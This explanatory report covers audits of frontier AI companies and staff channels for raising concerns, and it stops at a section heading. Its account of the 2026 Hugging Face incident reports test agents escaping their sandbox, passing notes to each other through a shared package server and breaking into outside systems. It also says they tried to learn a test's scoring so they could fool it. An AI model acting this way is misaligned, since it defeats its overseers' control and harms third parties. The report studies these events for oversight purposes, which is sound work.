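# Independent Audits of AI Development and Internal Channels for Reporting Concerns

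## What are AI development audits and concern-reporting channels?

An audit of AI development is a structured examination of a company that builds AI models, in which people independent of the work check whether the company's safety claims are true and whether its practices are good enough. A concern-reporting channel is an organised way for people, most often the company's own staff, to raise a concern and get a response. Both exist because AI companies know far more about their models than outsiders do and keep much of that knowledge confidential, sometimes for good reason.

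Most of the discussion concerns frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for such audits, defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A model at the frontier today will therefore drop out of the category as better ones appear. Under the proposal's definition, a company counts as a developer if it trains a frontier model from scratch or substantially extends one, for instance by training it further, but not if it only builds a product on someone else's model.

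### From plan to release

A developer first decides how much computing power and which data to use, and what the model should be able to do. Software then trains the model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Further training shapes the model for particular kinds of work. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser, and the software adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scored well.

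Developers test a model during and after training. Their staff often use it to write code or run experiments before customers have access, and developers call this internal deployment. Release to customers is called external deployment. After release, the company watches for misuse and keeps changing the model and the software around it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts the company's safeguards by roughly these stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests whether a model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, it also has to guard against large-scale misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this layering defence-in-depth. The layers are meant to prevent disaster if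 one safeguard fails.

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. In 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with safeguards deliberately reduced, when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

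Companies therefore also make risk decisions during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives examples from that summer. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research environments. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also began requiring monitoring whenever Astra, a then unreleased model with possibly critical hacking ability, used tools. An auditor who arrived just before a launch would have missed these decisions.

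At OpenAI, such decisions formally go through a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership decides. A model that OpenAI classes as having High capability in a dangerous field must have adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level must have them during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group works from two internal reports, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards work.

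Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety procedure. Specialists draft a risk assessment and colleagues look for weaknesses in it before the two officers decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the trust must first explicitly approve the assessment. In both companies, the executives who decide are also responsible for commercial success, which is one reason outsiders want someone else to check their decisions.

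### What outsiders can read

Outsiders see little of this directly. They mostly rely on documents that the developer publishes about itself.

A safety framework is a developer's procedure for testing its models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, the evaluation group that introduced the idea in 2023, counted twelve companies that had published one. All twelve frameworks included measures to limit dangerous uses of a model and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require new safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Eight included conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. California law now requires large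 frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company may have more than one framework. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* overlaps with its Preparedness Framework and serves as the public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

A system card describes a particular model's behaviour, the tests it went through and their results, and sometimes the findings of outside testers. The developer usually publishes it when the model is released.

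A risk report is broader than a system card and isn't tied to a model's launch. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models, along with any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must describe the specific ways it thinks a catastrophe could happen, the evidence on each, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Suppose a model did well in the tests described in its system card, but staff have since given it much freer access to the company's computers. The system card may still be accurate, but the next risk report should cover the change.

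When Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Outsiders can therefore learn of those risks up to a month after the company does, even when it follows its policy.

OpenAI has argued for a stricter kind of document, the safety case, which is a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, based on evidence. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats the full safety case as a goal to work towards, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

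### Evaluation, verification and audit

Suppose a system card includes the sentence "this model was tested for biological risk before staff used it". An outsider could check this claim in several quite different ways.

Verifying the claim, or finding out whether it is true, requires the test records, the log of when staff first had access, and proof that both refer to the same version of the model. The version is easy to overlook, but it matters because training produces a series of versions, and a test on an early one may reveal little about a later one that has learned more.

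Evaluating something means finding out how capable, safe or adequate it is. The biological test is an evaluation of the model, in which specialists might ask it difficult laboratory questions and compare its answers with those of experts. An outsider can also evaluate the company's testing, by checking whether the questions covered the steps an attacker would actually struggle with and whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do. If not, the sentence in the system card is true but gives the reader almost no information.

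Anthropic's 2024 review of its first year under its own framework illustrates the difference between the two. Anthropic (2026) still lists the shortfalls in its public log of policy changes. Staff had finished one round of evaluations three days late, which anyone with the two dates could verify. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Identifying that problem required someone who understood the tests. Anthropic concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk, which was again a self-assessment.

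Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the general word for either activity. They reserve "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, and the frontier AI audits they propose combine both activities: outsiders verify the developer's claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards, using non-public information. An auditor of the sentence about biological testing would begin with a standard, perhaps the company's own framework. Does it require the test to come before internal use? What does it count as an adequate test? The auditor would then verify the dates and the version, evaluate the test, perhaps look at how the company had handled other models, and state how much confidence the conclusion deserves. (For that last purpose the same proposal has four grades, the AI Assurance Levels.)

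Much useful outside work is narrower than an audit. For example, a group that tests a model with its own biology questions has evaluated the model but has not audited the company, and it does not know when the company's staff began using the model.

### Who does the checking

The team that built or tested a model checks it first. That team knows the work best, but it also suffers if a bad result delays the launch. A separate unit of the same company can check the team. The most independent unit of this kind is internal audit, which reports to the board on whether the company's controls work and stays out of the decisions it examines. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a different role because its recommendations are part of the decision-making.

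In auditing, both of these are first-party checks because the company is examining itself. A second-party check comes from someone with a business interest in the result, such as a bank that inspects a model before buying access. A third-party check comes from someone independent of both buyer and seller.

According to Brundage and colleagues, a company's statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but often cannot see enough to assess the risk. An audit is meant to give outsiders that access. Anthropic has so far committed to parts of one. About once a year, it will commission a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures in its framework. This is mostly verification, and the policy excludes the quality of the results from the review. Anthropic is also working towards having outside experts publish their judgement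 of the reasoning in its risk reports, which is mostly evaluation.

Governments can also test models, sometimes with sensitive information that private testers lack. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes combining a company's own evaluation with independent assessment and government testing. The government testing would be mandatory before the most advanced models are released.

### Reporting channels

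The checks described so far start when somebody decides to look, whereas a report comes from somebody who has already seen a possible problem. The channel may be a named officer, an anonymous web form or a telephone line run by an outside firm. At Anthropic, for example, staff can report suspected breaches of the safety framework anonymously or by name, and can choose between recipients. Whatever the channel, somebody must have the duty to receive the report, look into it and reply.

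People use such channels, and others outside the company, for several purposes. The table keeps to the example of the biological test.

| Kind of report | From whom, to whom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal concern | A member of staff, to a manager or designated officer | A researcher tells the officer that colleagues were using the model a week before the test |
| Whistleblowing to an authority or the press | An insider, to someone outside the company | The researcher gets no answer and goes to a regulator |
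| Incident report | The people involved or the company, to a safety team, a regulator or the public | The company records that the untested model gave an employee dangerous laboratory instructions |
| Outsider's complaint | A user, customer or independent researcher, to the company or an authority | A customer finds that the released model answers questions that it should refuse |

Whistleblowing, in its wide sense, is an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to anyone able to act on it. This includes raising a serious concern inside the company, but not asking what the rules require. Anthropic added a route for informal questions of that sort in early 2026. Going to a regulator or a journalist is usually riskier for the insider than reporting internally. The company may retaliate by dismissing the person or shutting them out of work, and may accuse them of breaking a confidentiality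 agreement.

An incident report records an event so that people can respond to it and learn from it. It need not accuse anyone, and its writer may be the person who made the mistake. Someone who complains from outside a company has no job there to lose, but seldom knows what happened inside. For example, a firm in Hugging Face's position can report that an intruder got into its systems, but explaining how a model escaped from a test requires OpenAI's staff and records.

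### How the two fit together

An auditor sees only the evidence it requests. The biological test results and access log it receives may be fully consistent, but a member of staff may know that the test used an earlier version of the model, or that another team reached the model through a different system whose log nobody requested. Auditors can learn some of this through interviews, which Brundage and colleagues count among the things an auditor needs. But the person with the concern may not be on the list of interviewees, or may not want to speak in a meeting that their employer has arranged.

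Reports, in turn, depend on auditors. A researcher who says that testing was inadequate has usually seen only part of the company's work and may be mistaken, so someone with access, skill and independence has to check the claim. When the report concerns senior management, an investigation by their subordinates will persuade few people, whatever the result.

Anthropic's policy already links outside audits to internal reporting of concerns. The company must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Anthropic's officers, board or trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. However, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and are expected to raise concerns if they think the public version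 leaves out too much. A concern from one of them could therefore lead to an outside review of material whose importance the public could not judge.

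## Why are written risk procedures not enough on their own?

A published safety framework describes what a company intends to do before it releases a dangerous model, but someone still has to find out what the company actually did. The company also interprets its own framework and can amend it, and the people who apply it lose out when it delays a launch. Outsiders usually can't see when staff depart from it. If all this is true, someone could read every published document and still be badly wrong about how safely the company works.

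Written risk procedures can fail even when everyone is honest, because a company can misread its own rule or not notice that a safeguard has stopped working.

### Design and operation

Auditors assess whether a control, meaning any measure intended to prevent or catch a problem, is well designed and whether it operates effectively. A control is well designed if it would work when carried out as written. It operates effectively if people carried it out properly throughout the period under review. An auditor can judge the design largely from documents, by working out what could get past the control, but needs records to judge its operation. If the rule is that an engineer looks at every security alert within an hour, the auditor picks some alerts from the past six months and finds out who looked at each one, when, and what they did next.

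In the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was running hacking tests on agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own. It kept them in sandboxes without direct internet access. To install software, the agents went through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted and that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many of the test environments shared one login for this server. This design weakness let agents that were supposed to work alone leave each other notes on the server without breaking into anything. By May 26, some agents had also exploited a flaw in the server to get online.

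OpenAI's monitoring did pick up signs of trouble. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents that were scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test, saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

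In late May, one team saw agents using the message board and getting unauthorised internet access. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 response.

OpenAI had isolation, monitoring and incident response, and a written description of these arrangements would have listed all three. The staff on call on June 27 may have followed their instructions. A procedure can fail even when staff follow it, if it leaves the decision to stop a test with people who don't know what another team saw a month earlier.

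### Who decides what a rule means

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. The group said that a model at this level required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

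OpenAI's defence rests on a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which says the company had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could suggest that any internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability required the safeguards. According to the note, OpenAI had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company judged that this model lacked that ability.

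However, OpenAI acknowledged in the same system card that it lacked good tests and thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as the existing benchmark TerminalBench. It had earlier listed long-range autonomy among the capabilities for which it was still developing tests. Its reading of the rule therefore made the safeguards depend on something it couldn't yet measure well.

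OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. For autonomy, it accepted that the model hadn't demonstrated the ability on the substitute tests and that internal experts agreed. But US government testers found that the model was still producing new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and the Midas Project noted that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Neither finding shows that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, but both make it harder to rule out.

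Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous. OpenAI's critics may be right, but even if they aren't, the company wrote the rule, discovered the ambiguity, resolved it in its own favour, chose the tests and launched the model. OpenAI did disclose its interpretation on the day of the launch, but nobody outside the company had the authority to decide the matter beforehand. California's attorney general could do so afterwards, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

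A week later, a similar question came up at Google. The company's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The fullest account of what followed is *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, in which Gallagher, a critic, sets out the Midas Project's findings.

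When the group asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Someone with access to Google's records could settle the question quickly by checking which weights Deep Think was running for users on February 12 and when Google had tested them.

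More precise wording would help with some of these disputes, but not all, because a company can still dispute which models a limit covers. xAI's framework set an exact limit: the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week after publishing the limit, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

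### Who can change a rule, and who pays for keeping it

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause if a model reached a certain capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had them could mean a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

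Changing a rule openly is different from breaking it, since anyone can compare the two versions. Karnofsky's explanation is also a decent argument for the change, because if a rule punishes a company for an honest measurement, its staff will be tempted to measure badly. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep. An auditor who only compared Anthropic's conduct with the policy in force couldn't have helped those outsiders, because the policy no longer included the promise to pause.

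Karnofsky's remark is also the best evidence that the people applying a framework feel pressure to avoid delay, because he has no obvious reason to exaggerate it. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) gives a second account, from OpenAI. It quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no additional security measures followed.

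Still, companies do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model after seeing new kinds of failure. But in that case, as when OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, something had already gone visibly wrong. Delaying a launch over a test result that may turn out to mean nothing is harder, and that is the decision a safety framework is supposed to govern.

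### How the Hugging Face incident came to light

The order in which the companies learned and disclosed the facts shows how little an outsider could have known at each point.

| Date in 2026 | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet | |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI finds that agents control its package server, repairs it and resumes testing | |
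| July 11–13 | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent and doesn't know which model was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence of its models' role, and it informs Hugging Face | |
| July 21 | | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
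| August 5 | | OpenAI staff describe the message board at the Black Hat security conference |
| August 26 | | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, publish theirs |

OpenAI didn't know that its own models were the intruders when Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared, so at least part of the delay wasn't concealment. The alert on July 19 concerned different activity, inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's staff linked its models to the intrusion the next day, after they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and the two companies compared findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI went public the day after its staff made the link.

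A company can't report a failure it hasn't noticed, which is a problem for anyone who relies on its documents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists among the main findings of OpenAI's report that the company was unaware of the attack for a week. Hugging Face, however, had detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own.

People at OpenAI did, however, know about some of the earlier events. The company reported a vulnerability to Artifactory's maker on July 6, but the public heard nothing about agents escaping their restrictions. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California's law did not require OpenAI to report the later attack.

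When OpenAI (2026) first announced its models' role on July 21, it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This accurately described the July 19 alert, but the statement didn't mention the alerts of June 27 and July 5, so readers had no way to know about them. It also presented the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a hacking test. METR and Redwood later concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could fool it.

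More cases emerged in September, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government agency websites. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three critics of OpenAI, says the company kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to criticism of the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

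### Grading companies from what they publish

The most systematic attempt to judge AI companies from the outside is the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. The July 2026 edition covered nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Staff gathered evidence from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew about, using absolute standards and weighing the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade.

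No company did well. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. In July, Anthropic kept its C+ and OpenAI slipped to a C, level with Google DeepMind. On safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's one-step drop in the overall grade doesn't mean much, because the institute had added two indicators and a new panel member since December, and the grades depend heavily on judgement.

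The institute found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. It wanted OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. It couldn't establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. It urged Meta to set up a way to audit its framework. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause.

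The institute is candid about how far this method can go. It can't verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also struggles to distinguish a company that works badly from one that merely discloses little. Some important practices are almost invisible from outside, including how much a company spends on protecting its model weights, so the index leaves them out. (It does grade whistleblowing policies, which raise measurement problems of their own.)

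For the July edition, for example, the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and sent it to the experts that day. By then, OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet without permission for at least a week, and a team at the company had seen it happen. The experts were judging, among other things, how well each company monitors and controls its models during internal use, but they didn't have the most relevant fact. Nobody can say whether they would have graded OpenAI differently if they had known.

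### What written procedures are good for

Written procedures are still useful because they let outsiders hold a company to what it published. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was possible only because OpenAI had published a framework, and then a system card in which it admitted the discrepancy. DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework in July, so nobody could accuse them of breaking one. Companies should keep writing their procedures down even though they don't always follow them.

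Where the law makes frameworks binding, as in California, a company can also be fined for breaking its framework. This strengthens the case for relying on documents, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Gallagher says that shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to comply with it and left the detailed commitments in its voluntary policy. Even with such a law, someone still has to find out whether the company complied.

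Another defence is that the science is too immature for rigid rules. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, has argued that the flexibility of California's law is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. OpenAI's July pause supports this, because the company's existing tests had missed the kinds of failure that prompted it, and a fixed list of tests would have missed them too. Companies need to be able to revise their procedures, but they don't need to be the sole judges of what the current version means. They could also record an interpretation, with reasons, before a launch depends on it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August. That version would be an obvious place to settle what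 the disputed clause means.

The most serious objection to auditing is that audits can become paperwork themselves. Gallagher, who favours independent checks, concedes that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its thinner document, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. In the United States, a board separate from the companies and supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that financial auditors apply. AI has no equivalent. For now, an AI auditor who only checks compliance with the developer's own rules may certify that the company has followed rules that require little of it.

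An audit can also cover too short a period. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the events of July 7 to 13, the week of the attack. That was enough to correct the account of what the agents were trying to do, but it left out the June 27 alert and the decision to restart the tests, which an auditor would examine to find out why OpenAI's safeguards hadn't worked. Outside reviewers also need staff who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an evaluator of this incident. The two sides dispute the circumstances.

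## What should an audit of AI development examine?

An auditor can accurately describe everything a company showed them and still mislead readers about how dangerous the company's work is. For example, an auditor who examined only the products OpenAI sells would have had no reason to look at the internal hacking test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The fullest plan for a wider kind of audit is the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Brundage, the lead author, is an advocate as well as a researcher. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he introduces a nonprofit he co-founded to work out how to make such audits "effective and universal". But he and his co-authors are open about which parts of their plan nobody can carry out yet.

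### Why audit the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one part of a company and draw conclusions about the whole. They describe several ways an auditor can make this error.

A developer runs many models at once, including saved versions from training, research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who tests only the flagship model may find good safeguards and miss a riskier version that staff use. A product can also change while its model's weights stay the same. The company may give the model a new tool, loosen a filter or change the rules that decide which model answers which user, so a test result from March may not describe the product in April.

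Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may carry it out when other software breaks the task into many innocent-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe. A company may also protect its public interface well but its model weights badly, in which case a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

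The proposal has auditors examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance. A company that can't account for a large share of its chips' running time may be hiding a training run, or may not know what its own staff are doing. Governance includes who makes safety decisions, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff cut corners. Examining governance also helps auditors judge how far to trust the other evidence, because a test report is less reliable if its writers needed the launch to go ahead.

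Within these parts, auditors would look for four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with making weapons
- harmful behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended
- security failures, such as the theft of model weights
- harm that grows out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that these categories covered every case that involved frontier AI and caused serious harm. They left out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. By their reading, the California and New York laws on frontier AI don't cover the fourth kind, so an auditor who checked only compliance with those laws could ignore it.

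Other evaluators also want audits to have a wide scope. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for outsiders to assess companies' training, deployment, oversight and safeguard practices as well as their models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess the risk from each company "as an entity".

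Companies have mostly promised less. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's framework provided for outsiders to check its security controls and stress-test its safeguards, but not to audit whether the company followed the framework. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came closest to a full commitment, with yearly external audits of compliance. Internal audit was almost entirely absent from the frameworks.

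An auditor who tries to cover a whole company may examine each part too superficially. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit may concentrate on one area, provided that its report explains how that area relates to the rest of the company and that other audits cover the areas it leaves out.

### How much can an auditor rule out?

An auditor who spent a year with a company's logs can deserve much more trust than one who spent three weeks with its model. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show this difference. The proposal's cost figures are rough estimates.

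| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, mostly from the outside; some internal documents; a few key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
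| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; full safety cases; staff from several departments | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion between several parties; compromised chips |
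| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings, with several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor accepts without checking. For example, a company might not mention that some staff use a version of its best model with the safeguards removed.

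An AAL-1 auditor would probably never find out about the extra, unprotected version, because an auditor at this level relies heavily on management's formal statements, and a statement that omits the version looks just like a complete one. An AAL-2 auditor gathers evidence directly, for instance by rerunning some of the company's own tests and checking that the model under audit is the one customers use. This auditor might come across the unprotected version in an interview or a computing record, but would still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

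By AAL-3, software continuously tracks the company's deployments and computing use, and the auditor may follow up anything that looks odd. Somebody would have to interfere with the monitoring to keep the version secret. At AAL-4, auditors assume the company will cheat whenever it can. They verify the chips themselves, arrive unannounced and offer bounties to insiders who reveal unaccounted-for computing. The idea comes partly from arms control, and the people who proposed it think an AI agreement between the United States and China might need this level.

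Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

A high assurance level means the auditor is confident in the finding, even if the finding is that the company's safeguards are terrible. AAL-1 or AAL-2 shouldn't reassure anyone who suspects the company of lying. The proposal acknowledges that financial audits still have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, after more than a century of practice.

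### Which records would an auditor want?

Brundage and colleagues list dozens of kinds of evidence, from model weights to casual conversations. The most useful records are roughly the following, sorted by stage of development.

| Stage | Records | Questions they help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Computing budgets, minutes of the meeting that approved the training run, forecasts of the model's abilities | Did anyone consider the risks before committing the chips? |
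| Training | Training-run logs, dated versions of the model, summaries of the training data, alerts | Which version existed when? Did staff run the tests that were due along the way? |
| Testing | Test questions, prompts, scoring rules, raw answers, a version of the model without safeguards | Did the testers try hard enough? Did they leave out bad results? |
| Internal deployment | Access logs, permissions given to agents, approval requests, monitoring alerts | When did staff start using the model, and what could it reach? |
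| Release | The release checklist, the full safety case, emails about the decision, objections from staff | Did the company meet its own conditions before the launch? |
| After release | Changes to settings, incident reports, user complaints, letters from outside researchers | Is the product still the one that was tested? How fast did the company react to problems? |

An auditor can inspect some of these areas less often than others. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A large training run, a release or a serious incident should prompt a separate review. Software can monitor settings that change daily.

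Documents alone are not enough, however. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. Someone has to explain which documents matter. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), staff who know that an auditor will read their messages may also move awkward discussions somewhere that leaves no record.

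### From a claim to a test

A company's claim that every internal deployment of its models had a safety review is a good one to audit, because models have already done harm at that stage and a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim. If a company says only "we thought about safety before deploying this system" (an example from Brundage and colleagues), the auditor has almost nothing to verify and needs a standard from elsewhere, such as the law or good industry practice.

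Next, the auditor has to decide what would make the claim true, including whether a researcher trying out a new version for an afternoon counts as a deployment and whether a five-minute chat with a colleague counts as a review. The auditor might settle on this criterion: before anyone outside the training team used a version of the model, a reviewer from another team had assessed that version, with the permissions it would have, and signed the result. It's best to write the criterion down before opening the records. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed the risk of a company interpreting its own rule when a launch depends on the answer.

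Many promises in safety frameworks are too broad to test as a single item. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking them into controls that an auditor can mark yes or no. For example, their mock controls for keeping a safety case accurate after release include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the threats every quarter. The company, or a firm it hires, would draw up the controls beforehand, which simplifies the audit for everyone involved but also lets the company choose controls that are easy to meet. The auditor should therefore also judge how well the controls are designed, which Homewood and colleagues leave to a separate adequacy review.

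The same paper sorts evidence into four tiers, and the example shows why an auditor would want all of them. An organisation chart (structural evidence) names the people who should do the reviews, and the signed forms (procedural) suggest that they did. Interviews with the reviewers (operational) may reveal that they had ten minutes for each form. Server logs (technical) show when people started using the model. If a reviewer signed on March 3 and the first user logged in on March 1, the deployment fails the test even though the form looks perfect.

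### What a sample of 59 can show

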